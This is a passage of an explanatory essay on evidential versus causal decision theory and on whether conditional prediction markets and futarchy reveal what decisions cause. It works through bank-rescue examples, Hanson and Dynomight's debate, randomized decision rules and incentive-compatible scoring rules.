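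A smoker in the 1950s might not have known whether smoking caused cancer or a shared genetic cause explained the correlation. Stalnaker considers a man who thinks the two equally likely. He notes that the link between an act and an outcome can have a causal part and a non-causal part, which may reinforce each other or cancel out. The causal theorist wants the man to count only the causal part, which is the risk that smoking would add. The bank example also has both parts, with a causal effect of −6.7 points and a selection part of +30.9.

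### The tickle defence

Eells argued in the early 1980s that the evidential theory gives the right advice. The gene presumably makes people smoke by giving them a desire to smoke, and you can tell whether you have that desire. If you feel it (the "tickle"), you already have evidence that you carry the gene, and going on to smoke gives you no more. The evidential theory therefore also recommends smoking.

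A regulator that has read a bank's file learns nothing more about the bank's condition from its own decision. The interventional and observational calculations therefore give the same chance of failure, which is 40% with a rescue and 60% without for a weak bank, and 1% and 2% for a sound one.

The defence also works for a regulator with much less information. Suppose an official has no file, only a feeling of worry after meeting the bank's managers. Weak banks give rise to the worry 80% of the time and sound ones 10% of the time, and the official has always rescued the banks that worried them. The record would be the same as before, with failure rates of 31.2% and 7.0%. An official who looked only at that record might conclude that it is better to withhold rescues. But one who notices the worry can take it into account first:

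| | Chance the bank is weak | Failure with a rescue | Failure without |
|---|---|---|---|
| The official is worried | 77.4% | 31.2% | 46.9% |
| The official is not worried | 8.7% | 4.4% | 7.0% |

A rescue lowers the risk in both rows. The misleading comparison was between 31.2% in the top row and 7.0% in the bottom row, but no official ever has to choose between those two figures.

Similarly, in the Tesla example, Denholm knows whether she hates Musk, so she learns nothing about her own motives by firing him, though investors might.

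### Where the defence fails

The tickle defence assumes that an agent's choices depend only on their beliefs, desires and deliberation, and that the agent knows what these are. *Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory* (1988) lists both assumptions among its key ideas. Either assumption can be false. Many people act on motives they do not recognize. An official may have picked up a worry from the managers' manner without noticing it, and then cannot fill in the table above.

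Eells's critics, Lewis among them, argue that a theory of rational choice should also give good advice to people who lack this self-knowledge. *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)* points out that maximizing expected value requires having beliefs and desires, but not knowing what they are.

Bas van Fraassen suggested a version in which the gene bypasses desire and instead affects whether an intention to smoke leads to smoking. Arif Ahmed, a defender of the evidential theory, replies that the agent's real options are then to try to smoke or not to try. Trying is no evidence of the gene, so the theory recommends trying. The commentary accepts this reply.

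Ahmed has another argument for people who do not know their own desires. Suppose you abstain from smoking because smoking would be bad news. You then learn from abstaining only that you reason this way, which has no bearing on your genes. The same applies to an official who is worried without knowing it and withholds a rescue because of the 31.2% figure. That figure came from decisions driven by worry, but this decision has a different source, so the record is a poor guide to it.

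The commentary raises doubts about whether the argument covers every case. It describes a gene that produces a desire so strong that carriers would rather smoke and get cancer than do neither. Suppose you do not have the gene but don't know that. Since carriers always smoke, abstaining would be strong evidence that you are not one, so according to the evidential theory you should abstain, even though you believe smoking is harmless. The commentary expresses some doubt that this case is coherent.

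In Newcomb's problem, your choice may never stop being evidence about the prediction, however long you deliberate. Brian Skyrms modeled an agent who leans toward whichever option currently looks better, and whose choice becomes less closely linked to the prediction as they grow surer of what they will do. The agent starts undecided and leans toward one box. The link then weakens until the extra $1,000 matters as much as the evidence, and the agent gets stuck there, almost sure of taking one box.

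Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, changes one assumption. In his model the link fades as the agent learns about their own inclinations, whether or not they are close to a decision. Deliberation then ends with the agent taking both boxes. He does not claim this settles every case. The theories can still conflict when agents expect not to be fully effective or when, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* says of his result, the predictor knows more about the agent's decision-making than the agent does.

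### Ahmed's case for the evidential theory

Ahmed's *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014) starts from the premise that we should prefer a theory of choice without causation, because it is simpler, unless the causal theory gives better advice. He goes through supposedly realistic cases in which it does and rejects nearly all of them, mostly with the tickle defence.

The exceptions Ahmed admits are versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma in which the two players think alike. Suppose each prisoner gets five years if both confess and one year if both stay silent. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other gets eight years. If you are 80% sure that your partner will do as you do, you can expect to serve four years on average if you confess (0.8 × 5) and 2.4 if you stay silent (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 8), so the evidential theory recommends silence. The causal theory recommends confessing,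 since that shortens your sentence whatever your partner does. Ahmed thinks neither answer is obviously wrong.

He also argues that the causal theory sometimes gives bad advice of its own. In one of his examples, you choose between two bets on P, the claim that the past state of the world was such as to cause you to take bet 2 now. Bet 1 wins $10 if P is true and loses $1 if it is false. Bet 2 wins $1 if P is true and loses $10 if it is false. Your choice cannot affect the past, and bet 1 pays better either way, so the causal theorist takes bet 1. But if the past determines everything we do, everyone who takes bet 1 loses $1 and everyone who takes bet 2 wins $1.

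Ahmed says in the abstract of *Causal Decision Theory: A Counterexample* (2013) that the causal theory can avoid the counterexample only through a modification that commits it to incompatibilism, the view that free choice and determinism cannot both exist. Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, takes Newcomb cases to support the causal side and Ahmed's examples to support the evidential side, and concludes that we need a new theory. Isaacs and Levinstein, in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* (2024), agree with Lewis that the evidential theory is flawed, but deny that Newcomb's problem shows it. The dispute is open, and the bet on the past seems to me to be a real problem for the causal side.

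### What this means for policy

The two theories agree on most policy questions. The finance ministry that had only the record and banned rescues because 31.2% is more than 7.0% made a mistake on both theories, because it used evidence about the regulator's decisions as if it were evidence about its own. An evidential decision theorist at the ministry would ask how likely a bank is to fail given that the ministry orders a rescue. The ministry has not seen the books, so its order is not evidence about a bank's condition, and the answers are 12.7% with a rescue and 19.4% without. The ministry was therefore not following evidential decision theory, although it may look that way. Some writers also charge decision markets, in which the prices of bets on each option settle a choice, with following that theory.

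A regulator that has read the file can make the same mistake by relying on a predictor that has not. The predictor's 31.2% is the correct conditional probability for someone who hasn't read the file. Because the regulator has read it, even a committed evidential decision theorist in its position should act on the 40% and 60% for a weak bank.

The theories agree whenever making the decision would give the decision-maker no new information about the potential outcomes. This is the ignorability condition, with K now standing for what the decision-maker knows. Lewis accepts that the noncausal theory works when the causal relations are right for it, "as they very often are". Horwich argues in *Decision Theory in Light of Newcomb's Problem* that intuitions about familiar decisions cannot settle the dispute.

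Some policy questions resemble Newcomb's problem because other people try to predict what an institution will do. Banks that expect a rescue take more risks, and refusing to rescue a bank in trouble cannot undo the risks it has already taken. Yet a regulator that refuses rescues will probably find that its banks have been careful. Much of the apparent conflict disappears if the regulator can credibly commit in advance, since the commitment causes banks to be careful and causal decision theorists can endorse it for that reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar position on Newcomb's problem, on which it is rational to cultivate a disposition to take one box even though taking one box is irrational. A refusal also affects what other banks expect in the future, and a causal analysis should include that effect.

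A conflict remains if two regulators trained on the same manual must decide, without consulting each other, whether to help pay for the rescue of a bank that operates in both countries. Each would rather the other paid, and each knows that the other probably reasons the same way. An evidential decision theorist may contribute because contributing is a sign that the other regulator will too. A causal decision theorist will not count that as a reason, and more data about banks would not settle which theorist is right.

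## Do conditional prediction markets say what an action would cause?

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if some event happens. If a contract pays $1 when a certain bank fails, and people trade it at 20 cents, the price is roughly a forecast that the bank has a 20% chance of failing. A conditional prediction market adds a condition, such as "the regulator rescues the bank". If the condition comes true, the contract works as usual, and otherwise the organizer cancels every trade and refunds the traders.

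The refund rule determines which question the price answers. Let p be the price of a contract that pays $1 if the bank fails, on condition of a rescue. A buyer's average profit is

P(rescue) × [P(fail | rescue) − p] + P(no rescue) × 0

The last term is zero because of the refund, so the buyer breaks even on average when p equals P(fail | rescue), however likely a rescue is. Below that price, buyers profit on average and bid the price up. Above it, sellers profit and push the price down. Leaving aside fees, thin trading and the cost of tying up money, the price settles at P(fail | rescue), which is the observational answer.

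In the bank example, the price is 31.2 cents, which matches the 31.2% failure rate among rescued banks. A trader who knows that an imposed rescue would leave a bank with a 12.7% chance of failing cannot profit from that knowledge. If she sold one contract on each of the 10,000 banks at 12.7 cents, the organizer would cancel the 6,900 sales on banks that got no rescue. On the other 3,100, she would take in $394 and pay out $967.

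### Hanson's own warning

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, proposed using conditional markets to guide decisions in a 1999 article. A decision market consists of one conditional market for each option, and the recommended option is the one with the best price. Hanson later called government by this method "futarchy". Voters and their representatives would choose a measure of national welfare, and the government would adopt a policy if traders expected higher welfare with it than without it. Some cryptocurrency projects govern themselves this way.

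Hanson raised the selection problem in an October 1999 talk and named it decision selection bias. In *Conditional Markets*, the slides for a 2002 talk, he warned that if traders expect the decision-makers to use information that traders lack, prices may contradict what the traders know. He also noted the connection with Newcomb's problem.

Hanson's standard example is a company deciding whether to dump its chief executive. His *Decision Selection Bias* draws this as an oval of equally likely possibilities, but a version with two possibilities works the same way. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the shares will be worth 110 if the company dumps the executive and 100 if it keeps him, and a 20% chance that they will be worth 110 if it dumps him and 130 if it keeps him. On average, dumping him is better, by 110 to 106. But the board knows which possibility is true, and keeps him only when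 that makes the shares worth 130. The contract conditional on keeping him therefore trades at 130 and the one conditional on dumping him at 110. An outsider who read these prices as the effects of each choice would conclude that the company should keep him.

Hanson designed his oval as a worst case, and he uses a series of differently shaped ovals to argue that the problem is rare overall. The series is weak evidence about real decisions because nobody knows which shapes are common. The decision-maker in his diagrams also always picks whichever option is better for the outcome people are betting on. The regulator in the bank example instead rations rescues by need, which produces a large bias in the opposite direction.

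### A confounder that everybody knows about

The decision-maker in Hanson's example has a secret. Anders_H (2015), in *Prediction Markets are Confounded*, gave an example with no secrets at all. Americans are about to elect either Hillary Clinton or Jeb Bush and want to know how the choice affects the risk of a North Korean nuclear attack. Rebels may overthrow Kim Jong-un first. Everybody knows that the world is in one of seven equally likely states, and that the choice of president makes no difference to the risk in any of them:

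| | Clinton wins | Bush wins |
|---|---|---|
| Kim stays in power | 2 states, 1 with an attack | 2 states, 1 with an attack |
| Rebels overthrow Kim | 1 state, no attack | 2 states, no attack |
| All states | 1 attack in 3 | 1 attack in 4 |

If somebody imposed either candidate on the country, the risk would be two in seven, or about 29%. But market prices would imply a risk of 33% under Clinton and 25% under Bush, because Kim is more often in power in the scenarios where Clinton wins. Voters who followed the prices would choose Bush even though that would not lower the risk.

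A commenter objected that the example depends on timing. If voters know by election day whether Kim is still in power, that day's prices will be the same for both candidates, at 50% if he is and zero if he is not. Anders_H accepted that the problem affects people who trade before the news about Kim arrives, when the election comes after it.

Anders_H considered two remedies. One is to run separate markets for each state of the confounder and combine the prices with the right weights, as the truncated factorization does with weak and sound banks. With ten yes-or-no confounders and two options, that takes 2,048 markets, and the organizer would have to refund all but one. People would also have to agree on what the confounders are. The other is for the government to commit to electing whichever candidate has the better price. Anders_H thought this would work in theory, because the price would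 then be the only thing that influenced the choice.

In 2017, Caspar Oesterheld argued that futarchy implements evidential decision theory. This is clearest when market prices determine the decision. In Newcomb's problem, contracts on the winnings from taking one box and from taking both would trade at the expected winnings given each choice, so a futarchy would take one box. This would hold even if every trader were a causal decision theorist, since anyone who traded at other prices would lose money.

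### Dynomight's two coins

In the 2022 blog post *Prediction market does not imply causation*, Dynomight argued that careless conditional markets have "all the same problems as observational studies". In 2025, Dynomight also criticized the remedy of letting the prices determine the decision.

An organizer has two coins and sells contracts on each that pay $1 for heads. When trading closes, the organizer flips the coin with the higher price and refunds the bets on the other. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B has a 59% chance of always landing heads and a 41% chance of always landing tails. Someone who wants heads and has to choose a coin now should choose A.

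Suppose everyone will learn before the market closes whether B always lands heads or always lands tails. If it always lands heads, its price will go to $1, the organizer will flip it and the contract will pay out. If it always lands tails, its price will collapse, the organizer will flip A and B's buyers will get their money back. A trader who pays 90 cents for B therefore gains 10 cents 59% of the time and loses nothing otherwise. Traders should bid B up towards $1, while A stays at 60 cents.

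The truth about B does not have to be certain to come out. Let r be the chance that it comes out before the close, and assume that the organizer flips B if it does not. The contract on B then survives if the truth comes out and is good (probability 0.59r), or if it does not come out (probability 1 − r). The break-even price is the chance that the contract survives and pays, divided by the chance that it survives:

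price of B = 0.59 / (0.59r + 1 − r)

With no chance of news, this price is 59 cents, which is correct. A 5% chance of news raises it to 60.2 cents, already more than A's price, and a 50% chance raises it to 74.2 cents. The traders are right to pay more, because the refund protects them from bad news about an uncertain option.

Critics of the example replied that nobody would overpay for a coin if their own bids might cause the organizer to flip it. They are right if no news can arrive, in which case the formula gives 59 cents. If news might arrive, the formula already includes the risk that the organizer flips B without that news.

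A high price for B does no harm if the truth about B always comes out before the market closes, because the organizer will then flip B only when it lands heads. Dynomight conceded that closing prices reflect causality in this version, and added a version in which they need not. Each day the organizer draws a number from 1 to 30, closes the market on a 1, reveals the truth about B on a 2, and otherwise does nothing. The market is as likely to close before the truth is revealed as after, so B trades at about 74 cents every day until one or the other happens. If the market closes first, the organizer flips B.

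That mistake lowers the chance of heads by only one percentage point because the coins are nearly equally good, but the loss can be much larger. With the same daily draw, a coin B that had only a 45% chance of being the always-heads kind would trade at 62 cents, and the organizer would flip it instead of a coin that lands heads 60% of the time.

### The Manifold test

Bolton Bailey, a user of the prediction market site Manifold, turned the example into a real market. The truth about B was due to come out 24 hours before the market closed. Traders soon sent B to 90%, according to the site's newsletter, *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*. Another user created derivative markets on both coins to try to close the gap, but it remained.

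This was a single market on a problem that anyone could solve with arithmetic. It shows that traders respond to the refund rule roughly as the theory predicts, but it cannot show how large the distortion is when people bet on wars or share prices.

The newsletter grants that the prices were wrong but calls the set-up as artificial as a gerrymandered election. The set-up needs exactly known odds, news about one option just before the close, and a market that resolves itself on its own prices. But the problem remains in more ordinary cases. The odds could be vague, as long as traders might learn more about B. Such news is common, because a company choosing between a familiar supplier and a new one will often find out more about the new one before it signs. And if a council decided after reading the prices, it could also act on later news, which would bring back the bias in Hanson's example.

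The newsletter also reports that Manifold's traders used decision markets to play rock paper scissors against a user called Tumbles, and won 4–3. Picking moves at random would win a best-of-seven match half the time, so the result is not evidence for futarchy, and the newsletter does not present it very seriously.

### A theorem about payouts

Dynomight has a proof that, given certain assumptions, no payout rule can get traders to reveal what they think an action would cause. In the proof, a trader pays x for a contract, the market closes at price y, and the outcome is z. The organizer may choose any payout that depends on x, y and z, except that if y is below some threshold, the action does not go ahead and the trader gets x back.

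Two traders might both think there is a 50% chance that the price will close above the threshold, and a 60% chance that the coin will land heads if the price does. If the price doesn't close above the threshold, one thinks the coin would have a 50% chance of heads, and the other thinks it would have a 10% chance. If somebody flipped the coin no matter what, the first trader would expect heads 55% of the time and the second 35%. But the contract is worth the same to both of them under any payout rule, because they agree about all the cases in which it pays and get their money back in the others. They will bid the same amount, so an organizer can't tell from their bids who holds which belief.

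The proof depends on the closing price being informative about how the coin will land. A trader who thought the two were unrelated would assign heads the same chance above and below the threshold, and an ordinary refundable contract would reveal that chance. The proof also requires that every bet be refunded when the price is low. Randomizing the decision removes this condition, because the organizer sometimes flips the coin even at a low price, and some bets then pay out in the cases where the traders disagree.

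### Price, then information, then decision

In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson agrees with Dynomight about the coins. He worked out decision trees for both versions, found that B trades well above 59 cents, and says it would be a mistake to base decisions on a naive reading of such prices. But he objects that in both versions, traders set a price, then information may come out, and then somebody makes a decision that depends on it. He considers this sequence avoidable and advises against it.

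He had already proposed ways to avoid it in two 2006 papers. One is to let people with access to the decision-maker's information trade. If the regulator's staff could bet on a bank whose books they had read, its prices would be right on both readings. Another is to announce the decision just before making it, so that traders need not worry that it will depend on information nobody has yet. *Decision Selection Bias* adds that the organizer should take the prices from a short, known period, and pay more for information just before that period so that any news comes out then. The organizer can also let the prices determine the decision directly.

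Dynomight's daily draw is a problem for this because nobody knows when the market will close. Hanson's solution is to hold a new decision market before each possible moment of decision, with three options: flip A, flip B, or wait. No news can arrive between the pricing and the flip, so A would trade at 60 cents and B at 59. Suppose the truth about B is as likely to come first as a forced choice. If the truth comes first, the organizer can pick the right coin and has an 83.6% chance of heads (0.59 + 0.41 × 0.60). If the forced choice comes first, the organizer flips A and has a 60% chance. The average is 71.8%, so the contract on waiting would trade at about 72 cents. The possibility of news, which had inflated the price of B, now raises the price of waiting instead.

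This also explains why the theorem does not refute Hanson. The theorem concerns a trader who does not know where the price will close. Moments before an announced close, a trader can see the price and knows roughly whether the action will go ahead, so they learn little from the close itself.

Hanson's conditions are hard to meet, though. Markets on whether a president's no-fly zone would lead to nuclear war meet none of them, because the president has not said when he will decide, does not trade, and will not follow the price. Prices in such markets are observational answers, as are the prices for most conditional questions that people now bet on, since the decision-makers pay the markets little attention.

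Letting insiders trade also assumes that they will bet on what they know. *Corporate Prediction Markets* (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2013) examines who traded in Google's internal markets, many of which were about whether the company would meet its quarterly goals. Employees who worked on the relevant project, together with their friends, made about 10% of the trades. They tended to bet on success and did not make systematic profits. A wider group of well-placed employees, such as long-serving engineers at headquarters, were less optimistic and made more money, so the market as a whole did better than the people closest to each project. This is encouraging when many people each know a little, but less so when only one person knows the crucial fact, as in the example of the Tesla chair who might hate Elon Musk. She would have to reveal her own motives by betting on them.

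### The bronze bull and the bailout

Hanson says that conditional and causal estimates differ only when the decision and the prices are based on different information. In January 2026 a critic of futarchy argued that they can differ even when only the prices influence the decision, because traders can create a confounder themselves.

Suppose a government is considering a proposal to spend half a billion dollars on a giant bronze bull in Times Square as a monument to prosperity, and the bull would do slightly more harm than good. If traders believe that a country approves such things only when it can afford to waste money, they will expect higher welfare if the bull is approved than if it is rejected. The contract conditional on approval will therefore trade at a higher price, and a government that follows the market will build the bull.

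The critic's formula assumes that the economy will be either good (G) or bad (B). Welfare without the policy is W_G in good times and W_B in bad times, and the policy changes it by τ_G or τ_B:

E[W | approve] − E[W | reject] = (W_G − W_B) × [P(G | approve) − P(G | reject)] + τ_B + (τ_G − τ_B) × P(G | approve)

The first term is approval's signal about the economy, and the other terms are the policy's effect in the cases where it wins approval. The bank example has a similar split between selection and effect. The actual effect of imposing the policy is P(G) × τ_G + P(B) × τ_B.

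Suppose good and bad times are equally likely, welfare is 100 in good times and 50 in bad, and the bull lowers it by one point in both. If the bull is approved 60% of the time in good times and 40% of the time in bad times, then before counting the bull's own effect, expected welfare is 50 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 10 points higher given approval than given rejection. The bull therefore looks nine points better than no bull, although it makes everyone one point worse off. Even approval rates of 51% and 49% would be enough to offset that one-point loss.

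A bailout has the opposite problem. Suppose it adds 10 points in bad times and nothing in good times, so imposing it would add five points on average. If the chance of approval is 30% in good times and 70% in bad times, expected welfare is 72 given approval and 85 given rejection. Market prices would favor rejecting a useful policy because its approval would suggest that a crisis was coming.

The critic compares these beliefs to superstitions. If all the traders trade on the belief that bulls go with good times, it becomes true, whether or not it was true before. The belief also lets traders avoid tying up money in a market whose bets the organizer will refund. A trader who privately expects bad times would otherwise have to bet in both markets, but if she knows that bad times will bring a rejection, she can put all her money in the rejection market.

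The formula shows what happens if approval goes with good times, but it assumes the approval rates that make this so. If the bull won approval every time, as its nine-point advantage suggests it would, approval would no longer be a sign of good times, the first term would disappear, and the bull would lose by a point. Approval can be evidence about the economy only if prices differ from one occasion to another because traders collectively know something about it.

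Hanson's timing condition then helps somewhat. Just before an announced close, everyone can see the prices, and whatever those prices imply about the economy applies to both contracts. A trader should value the bull contract at one point less than the other, whether they have become optimistic or pessimistic about the economy.

But this requires the last prices to contain everything that traders know. If they do not, each trader can still learn something from the final result about what the others know, and a smaller bias remains. The critic points out that this bias is largest when information is scattered and individual estimates are poor, which is when a market would be most useful. The price of the losing contract is also hard to correct. If everyone expects the bull to win, a trader who thinks the contract on rejection is too cheap can buy it, but she will probably only get her money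 back months later. She gains only if enough others join her to change the decision. The contract could therefore stay too cheap, and the wrong policy could pass.

Dynomight's argument needs the weakest assumption, that news might arrive between a trade and the decision, so it is a strong objection to reading an ordinary conditional market's price as a causal effect. It is much weaker against a market whose prices determine the decision at a known time. Hanson is probably right that such a market would avoid the largest errors, provided that closing prices reflect nearly all the relevant information and traders bother to correct prices even when their trades will probably be refunded. The bronze bull example shows how these conditions can fail, but nobody has measured how often they do.

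### Ford's car features

The critic's only field evidence comes from Ford, which ran internal markets on possible new car features, such as an in-car vacuum cleaner. A contract paid out if the feature reached a set level of interest in a focus group at a given price. The traders were too optimistic. The critic suspects decision selection bias, because an employee who thought the vacuum cleaner was silly might reason that the idea must have some merit if management paid to test it.

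Cowgill and Zitzewitz, who studied the data, note that in most decision markets the organizer cancels the trades if nobody takes the action. Ford never cancelled any trades, because it eventually showed all the features to focus groups. It combined the market's forecast with the focus group's verdict to get a less noisy estimate, and did not use the market to choose which features to test. Since Ford was going to test every feature, the fact that it tested a particular one was no evidence of that feature's quality. The critic's explanation could be right only if the traders misunderstood the rules and thought Ford would test some features and not others.

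Contracts that traded below about 70 cents were overpriced, paying out much less often than their prices implied. Features with mixed support among employees seem never to have reached the required level of interest. An automated market maker, a program that always offers to trade and moves its price as people buy and sell, started every contract at 50 cents. With few trades, a price can stay too close to where it started. Cowgill and Zitzewitz initially suspected that this caused the overpricing, but they found much the same pattern when they looked only at trades after the 25th, 50th or 100th in each contract, so the starting price cannot be the whole explanation.

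Employees may have been too hopeful about their company's ideas, or may have preferred buying to selling. The data cannot distinguish between these explanations, because betting on a feature's success at Ford always meant buying. The abstract of the journal version, *Corporate Prediction Markets* (2015), mentions an optimism bias only at Google, whereas the 2013 abstract also mentioned one at Ford.

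Traders' inexperience is another possible explanation. The data cover only the first 15 days. Ford then changed the rules so that contracts paid according to the final market price, which gave traders a reason to guess what other traders would do. In Ford's markets on weekly car sales, which lasted 13 weeks and had many of the same traders, the early biases had essentially disappeared by the end. Those markets also had a mean squared error 25% lower than that of the company's own expert, although with so few weeks the difference could be chance (p = 0.104).

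Good sales forecasts, even over many years, would not show that a market can estimate the effect of a decision. To detect decision selection bias in the field, researchers would need both a market that refunds bets when the action does not happen and an independent measurement of the action's effect.

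## Does leaving some decisions to chance give the causal answer?

If the regulator in the bank example ignores the books and tosses a coin for each bank, rescuing it on heads, a weak bank is as likely to be rescued as a sound one. This removes the arrow from condition to rescue, so both readings give 12.7% with a rescue and 19.4% without. Randomized trials work for the same reason. Researchers don't need to know what the confounders are, because random assignment is unrelated to all of them.

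A regulator that decided every case by chance would make no use of what it knows. The usual proposal is therefore to decide a small share of cases by chance and the rest as before.

### Which price to read

Suppose a coin settles 5% of the 10,000 cases and the regulator settles the others after reading the books. The coin sends a rescue to 250 banks, and just under 32 of them fail. The regulator rescues 2,945 of the other 9,500, and just under 919 of those fail. In total, about 950 of the 3,195 rescued banks fail, or 29.7%. A contract that pays out when any rescued bank fails will therefore trade at 29.7 cents, only slightly below the 31.2 cents it would trade at without the coin. Among banks without a rescue, 7.5% fail, so a rescue still seems to raise the risk by 22 percentage points. With these numbers, the coin would have to settle about 76% of all cases before the prices for rescued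 and unrescued banks were equal.

To get the causal answer, the organizer has to refund every bet except those on banks where the coin decided. A buyer's average profit is then

P(coin decides, rescue) × [P(fail | coin decides, rescue) − p]

The first factor, 2.5% here, makes profits rare but does not change the 12.7-cent price at which they average zero.

The critic who devised the bronze bull example makes a similar point about futarchy. If a coin flip replaces the market's decision in a share ε of cases, the link between approval and good times weakens only by that share. If ε is 5%, approval rates of 60% in good times and 40% in bad times become 59.5% and 40.5%. Approval then makes the economy look 9.5 points better instead of 10, so a bull that does one point of harm still looks 8.5 points better than no bull.

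### Dice and vetoes

In an early design, from a 2006 article quoted in *Decision Selection Bias*, Hanson imagined a decision-maker who rolls two dice and, on a double one, flips a coin to decide whether to change policy. Traders would look at prices conditional on the double one and the result of the flip. A double one has a 1 in 36 chance, so each of the two contracts, one for each result of the flip, would take effect in one decision out of 72 on average.

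Dynomight describes a version with a 20-sided die. If the die lands on any number from 1 to 19, everyone gets their money back and the decision-maker does whatever they like, including following the market's prices. If it lands on 20, the bets stand and a coin flip determines the decision. In the 95% of cases where the bets are refunded, the regulator can read the books, change its mind or ignore the market, and the coin-settled contract will still trade at 12.7 cents.

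Randomly making changes that one would otherwise reject can be expensive, so Hanson now suggests that a futarchy randomly reject about 5% of the changes it would otherwise accept. He expects this to give good estimates of what happens without a change, though estimates of what happens with a change might still be biased. A commenter asked whether the market would have to be conditional on the decision being random.

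The bank example supports the commenter. If a random veto blocks 5% of the regulator's 3,100 rescues, 155 more banks go without one, and about 73 of them fail. Adding these banks to the 6,900 that the regulator left alone raises the failure rate without a rescue from 7.0% to 7.9%, still far from 19.4%.

A contract that stayed in force only for the vetoed banks would trade at 46.9 cents. This also differs from 19.4, because the vetoes fell at random on banks the regulator wanted to rescue. But it is the right figure to compare with 31.2%, the failure rate among the rescues that went ahead. The difference of 15.7 points is the true effect of a rescue on the banks this regulator chooses. With separate contracts for vetoed and completed rescues, the regulator could use Hanson's scheme to learn whether its own rescues work, without bias on either side of the comparison. The scheme would not show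 what a rescue would do for the banks the regulator leaves alone.

### A second market in place of the coin

In January 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander proposed a remedy that needs no randomness. His column *Mantic Monday* uses an election as the example. There is a 25% chance that someone strikes oil before the vote. Growth depends on the oil and on who wins:

| | Growth if Democrat wins | Growth if Republican wins | Chance Democrat wins |
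|---|---|---|---|
| No oil (75%) | 5% | 2% | 50% |
| Oil (25%) | 10% | 7% | 10% |

The Democrat adds three points of growth whether or not there is oil. But the Republican wins more often when there is oil, so ordinary conditional markets would forecast growth of about 5.3% under the Democrat and 3.9% under the Republican, a gap of only 1.4 points.

Alexander would add a second pair of markets, on what the prices in the first pair will be the day before the election. By then everyone will know whether there is oil. The Democrat's price will be 10% if there is oil and 5% if there is not, and the Republican's will be 7% or 2%. Today's forecast of those prices should be 6.25% for the Democrat (0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 5) and 3.25% for the Republican, which gives the correct gap of three points.

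The second pair of markets works because no trades are refunded. Both eve-of-election prices will exist whoever wins, so a trader weights the oil and no-oil cases by their unconditional probabilities, as the truncated factorization does. The same kind of markets would fix the example of Clinton, Bush and the North Korean rebels, giving a 29% risk of an attack under either candidate.

It does not help in the bank example. The public still has not seen the books on the eve of the regulator's decision, so the contract on a rescue trades at 31.2 cents, and a market that forecasts this price will also be at 31.2. Alexander acknowledges that hidden facts could leave some error. He imagines an economy that is doing well in a way no statistic shows yet, so that each voter knows only about their own good fortune and votes accordingly. He calls this example a stretch, and for elections he may be right,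 but a regulator, a board or a president usually knows things that traders will not learn before the decision.

There is also a practical weakness when one candidate is almost certain to win by the eve of the election. Traders will then expect a refund on the other candidate's contract and have little reason to price it carefully. The second market pays out according to that carelessly set price, which a trader could also push up or down with little money.

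### Paying for honest forecasts

The refund rule can distort prices even when traders are honest, and it can also reward lying. In *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, Chen, Kash and colleagues describe a project manager who will hire whichever of two developers has the better forecast for finishing on time. The current forecasts are 60% for developer A and 80% for developer B. An expert agrees with the forecast for B but thinks A's should be 70%.

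Suppose the manager pays for improvements to the forecasts with a scoring rule, a formula that sets the payment based on the actual result. The expert receives $100 times the change in the natural logarithm of the probability given to that result. If she honestly raises A to 70%, the manager hires B, voids the forecasts about A and pays her nothing. If she also lowers B to 69%, the manager hires A, and her correction earns her $2.16 on average. She loses no money by lying about B, because the manager voids the forecasts about B. Othman and Sandholm first formalized the problem in 2010 and showed that no scoring rule can make forecasters honest in a market that always picks the top-rated option.

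Chen and colleagues found a solution and proved that it is the only one. The manager has to give every option some chance of selection and divide each payment by that chance. Suppose the manager hires the favorite 99% of the time and the other developer 1% of the time. If the expert is honest, the manager hires A once in 100 times and pays the expert 100 times as much, so she still averages $2.16. If she lies about B, she still averages $2.16 on A, but once in 100 times the manager hires B and charges her 100 times the normal penalty for the false forecast. This costs her $3.07 on average, so she loses an average of 91 cents overall.

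In general, the chance of selection and the scaling cancel out, so an expert expects the same payment as from separate prediction markets on each option, and the decision no longer affects what she can expect to earn. This fails if an option has no chance of being chosen. If the manager is certain not to hire A, two experts who agree about B but disagree about A expect the same payment from any given report, because A's result will never come in. Honesty then can't be strictly best for both of them. If the first expects more from her own report than from the second's, the second also expects more from the first's report than from her own.

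Dynomight proposes a simple form of the same idea for a blogger who wants to use a market to choose which appeals from banned commenters to read. If the market gives an appeal more than a 25% chance of success, the blogger reads it and the bets stand. The blogger also reads one in ten of the other appeals, chosen at random, and the bets on those stand at ten times the stakes.

The scaling becomes expensive as the chances get smaller. If the payments on one developer could cost the manager at most $1,000 before scaling, a manager with a budget of $50,000 must give each developer at least a 2% chance, which leaves at most 96% for the favorite. The budget needed grows without limit as the favorite's chance approaches 100%.

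The rule makes it best for an expert to tell the truth if she thinks only about the payment for her current forecast, but someone who forecasts more than once might still profit by misleading others early on and correcting them later. Chen and colleagues also admit that a manager who promises to risk hiring the slower developer is "simply not credible". They have to assume that the manager keeps the promise and that the published chances are the real ones. The scheme would fail if the manager interviewed the developers after the market closed and acted on the interviews, whereas Dynomight's 20-sided die allows interviews on 19 rolls out of 20.

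*Securities Based Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2021) turns these scoring rules into tradable contracts. If a developer has a 2% chance of selection, the contract pays $50 if the manager hires that developer and the project finishes on time. Otherwise it pays nothing, and there are no refunds. A trader who thinks the developer would finish on time 70% of the time values the contract at 0.02 × 0.70 × $50, or 70 cents, so its price can be read directly as an interventional probability. The average payoff is the same as under the scoring rule, but the spread is different. The buyer cannot lose more than the purchase price, but in this example loses all of it 98.6% of the time. The organizer faces rare and very large payouts. *Implementing Securities Based Decision Markets with Stochastic Decision Rules* (Wang, 2020) describes an insurance arrangement that passes this risk to a third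 party.

### Forecasting a proxy

Wang and Pfeiffer's *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) proposes a way to avoid random decisions altogether. In its example, a company is choosing between two product lines. The company has its own rough indication of whether a product will succeed, and so does each expert. The experts forecast the company's indication instead of the product's eventual success. The company can check these forecasts immediately, whichever product it chooses, so it can pay the experts for accuracy and then pick the better product.

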